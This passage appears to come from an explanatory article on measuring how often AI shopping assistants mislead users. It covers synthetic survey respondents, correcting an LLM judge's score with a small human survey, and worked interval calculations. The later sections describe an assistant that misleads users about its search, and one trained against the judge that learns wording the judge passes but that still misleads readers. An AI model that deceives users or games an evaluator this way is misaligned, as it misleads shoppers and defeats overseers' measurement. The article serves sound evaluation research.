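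Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, tried something similar with soft drinks. They created a GPT-4o "twin" for each of 461 people, using details such as age and occupation. The twins matched their human counterparts' choices about 79% of the time, but chose well-known brands too often and varied too little. Converting written answers into ratings, as Maier and colleagues had done, helped only partly.

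A bias towards famous brands would be a serious problem in an Eveready survey. Because of this bias, synthetic respondents might name Coca-Cola when shown an unfamiliar drink, and the survey would exaggerate the confusion. A control drink would remove some of these answers, but only if the model was equally biased when shown the control.

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) of the consulting firm Brattle recommend using synthetic respondents to decide whether to commission a human survey and how to design it, but not as evidence. Lawyers could use them, for example, to look for leading questions or to try several versions of a questionnaire before paying for a pilot study. They also warn that nobody yet knows whether synthetic answers preserve, distort or amplify the errors in the human surveys that models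 learn from.

Unlike the smokers' answers in the Zippo case, a model's answer doesn't express any buyer's state of mind, so an expert would have to show that it reliably predicts one.

### Correcting a large automated score with a small survey

A language model costs less to run than a human survey but makes mistakes. Researchers can run the model on thousands of outputs, run the survey on a few hundred, and use the survey to correct the model's average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions.

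Suppose a judge model flags 30% of 5,000 answers from the shopping assistant as misleading about its search. Researchers draw another 200 answers at random from the same records, show each to a different person, and ask that person questions about what the assistant did. The judge also labels these 200 answers.

| | Reader holds a false belief | Reader doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 38 | 20 | 58 |
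| Judge passes the answer | 6 | 136 | 142 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The judge flagged 29% of these answers, but only 22% of the readers were misled. The correction works like this:

1. On the 200 answers, the judge's figure is 29% − 22%, or 7 points, too high.
2. The judge probably makes a similar error on the other 5,000, so the researchers subtract 7 points from 30%. The corrected estimate is 23%.
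3. Both steps involve chance. The judge's average over 5,000 answers has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 / 5,000, or 0.00004. The difference between reader and judge is 1, 0 or −1 for each answer and has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so its average over 200 answers has a variance of 0.35² / 200, or 0.00061.
4. The variances add up to about 0.00065. The square root is 0.026, and 1.96 times that gives a margin of about 5 points.

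The corrected 95% interval therefore runs from about 18% to 28%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is right on average for yes-or-no labels, however bad the judge is. A worse judge just makes the interval wider.

The researchers can get a slightly better estimate by relying less on the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) starts from the human result and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's two averages. The researchers calculate that fraction from the data. In this example it is about 0.6, so the estimate is 22% + 0.6 × (30% − 29%), or 22.6%.

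| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30% | 1.3 points |
| Readers alone | 22% | 5.7 points |
| Judge corrected by readers | 23% | 5.0 points |
| Weighted correction | 22.6% | 4.3 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, about 29% to 31%, but that interval is probably far from the true figure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) similarly warns that ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores show differences that don't exist.

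The table also shows that the judge adds little here. Having it label 5,000 answers reduces the readers' margin from 5.7 points to 4.3 at best, and researchers could get the same reduction by surveying about 150 more people. A judge that agreed with readers more often would reduce the margin further. At about a cent each, the 5,000 labels would cost only about $50, so the correction may be worth using even when it helps modestly.

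The 22% is a raw share, so the researchers still need a control group. Suppose another 200 people read versions without the claims about the search, and 8% of them are mistaken. The net misled share is then 23% − 8%, or 15%, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

Researchers could also get the automated score from a simulated listener or synthetic respondents instead of a judge, because the correction requires only that the simulation's answers be somewhat related to people's. A model that can't realistically simulate a misled shopper may still be able to identify which answers are likely to mislead shoppers.

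### What breaks the correction

The 200 answers must be a random sample from the same population as the 5,000. If the researchers chose the 200 because they looked suspicious, the judge's error on them could differ considerably from its usual error. The readers also have to resemble real users, since the correction can't remove errors in the human survey.

The survey also has to ask readers what they believe. If it asked them to rate deceptiveness instead, as Abdulhai and colleagues asked their annotators to do, the correction would only make the judge's score match people's opinions about deception.

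Researchers must not adjust the judge on the same 200 answers they use to correct it. If they rewrote its instructions until it agreed with the readers on those answers, it would look more accurate than it is on other answers, and the correction would be too small. They also need enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15, but a survey of rare deception needs far more.

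A correction for one model may not work for another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a related correction based on the judge's error rates. Researchers can reuse those rates on new data if the judge recognises both right and wrong answers as well as it did on the original data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption by comparing two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge scored 0.09 for accuracy on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applying one model's error rates to both could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the wrong model was better. A company that updates its shopping assistant should therefore survey readers again before claiming that the new version misleads fewer people.

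Training a model against the judge is the most direct way to invalidate the correction. Suppose the developer rewards the assistant for answers that the judge passes, and the share flagged falls from 30% to 10%. Subtracting the old 7 points, the corrected figure falls from 23% to 3%. But the assistant may have learned to replace "I checked three stores", which the judge flags, with "after looking around, this is the best price", which it passes. If that wording misleads 20% of readers, the true figure has hardly changed.

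Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model in this way, using belief misalignment as part of the reward. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction in deception. Some of that reduction may be real, but they measured it with the score they had trained the model to reduce, so the model could also have learned what their simulated listener tends to misjudge. To find out, they would need to show conversations from before and after training to people who hadn't helped train the model, and ask them what they believed about the house.
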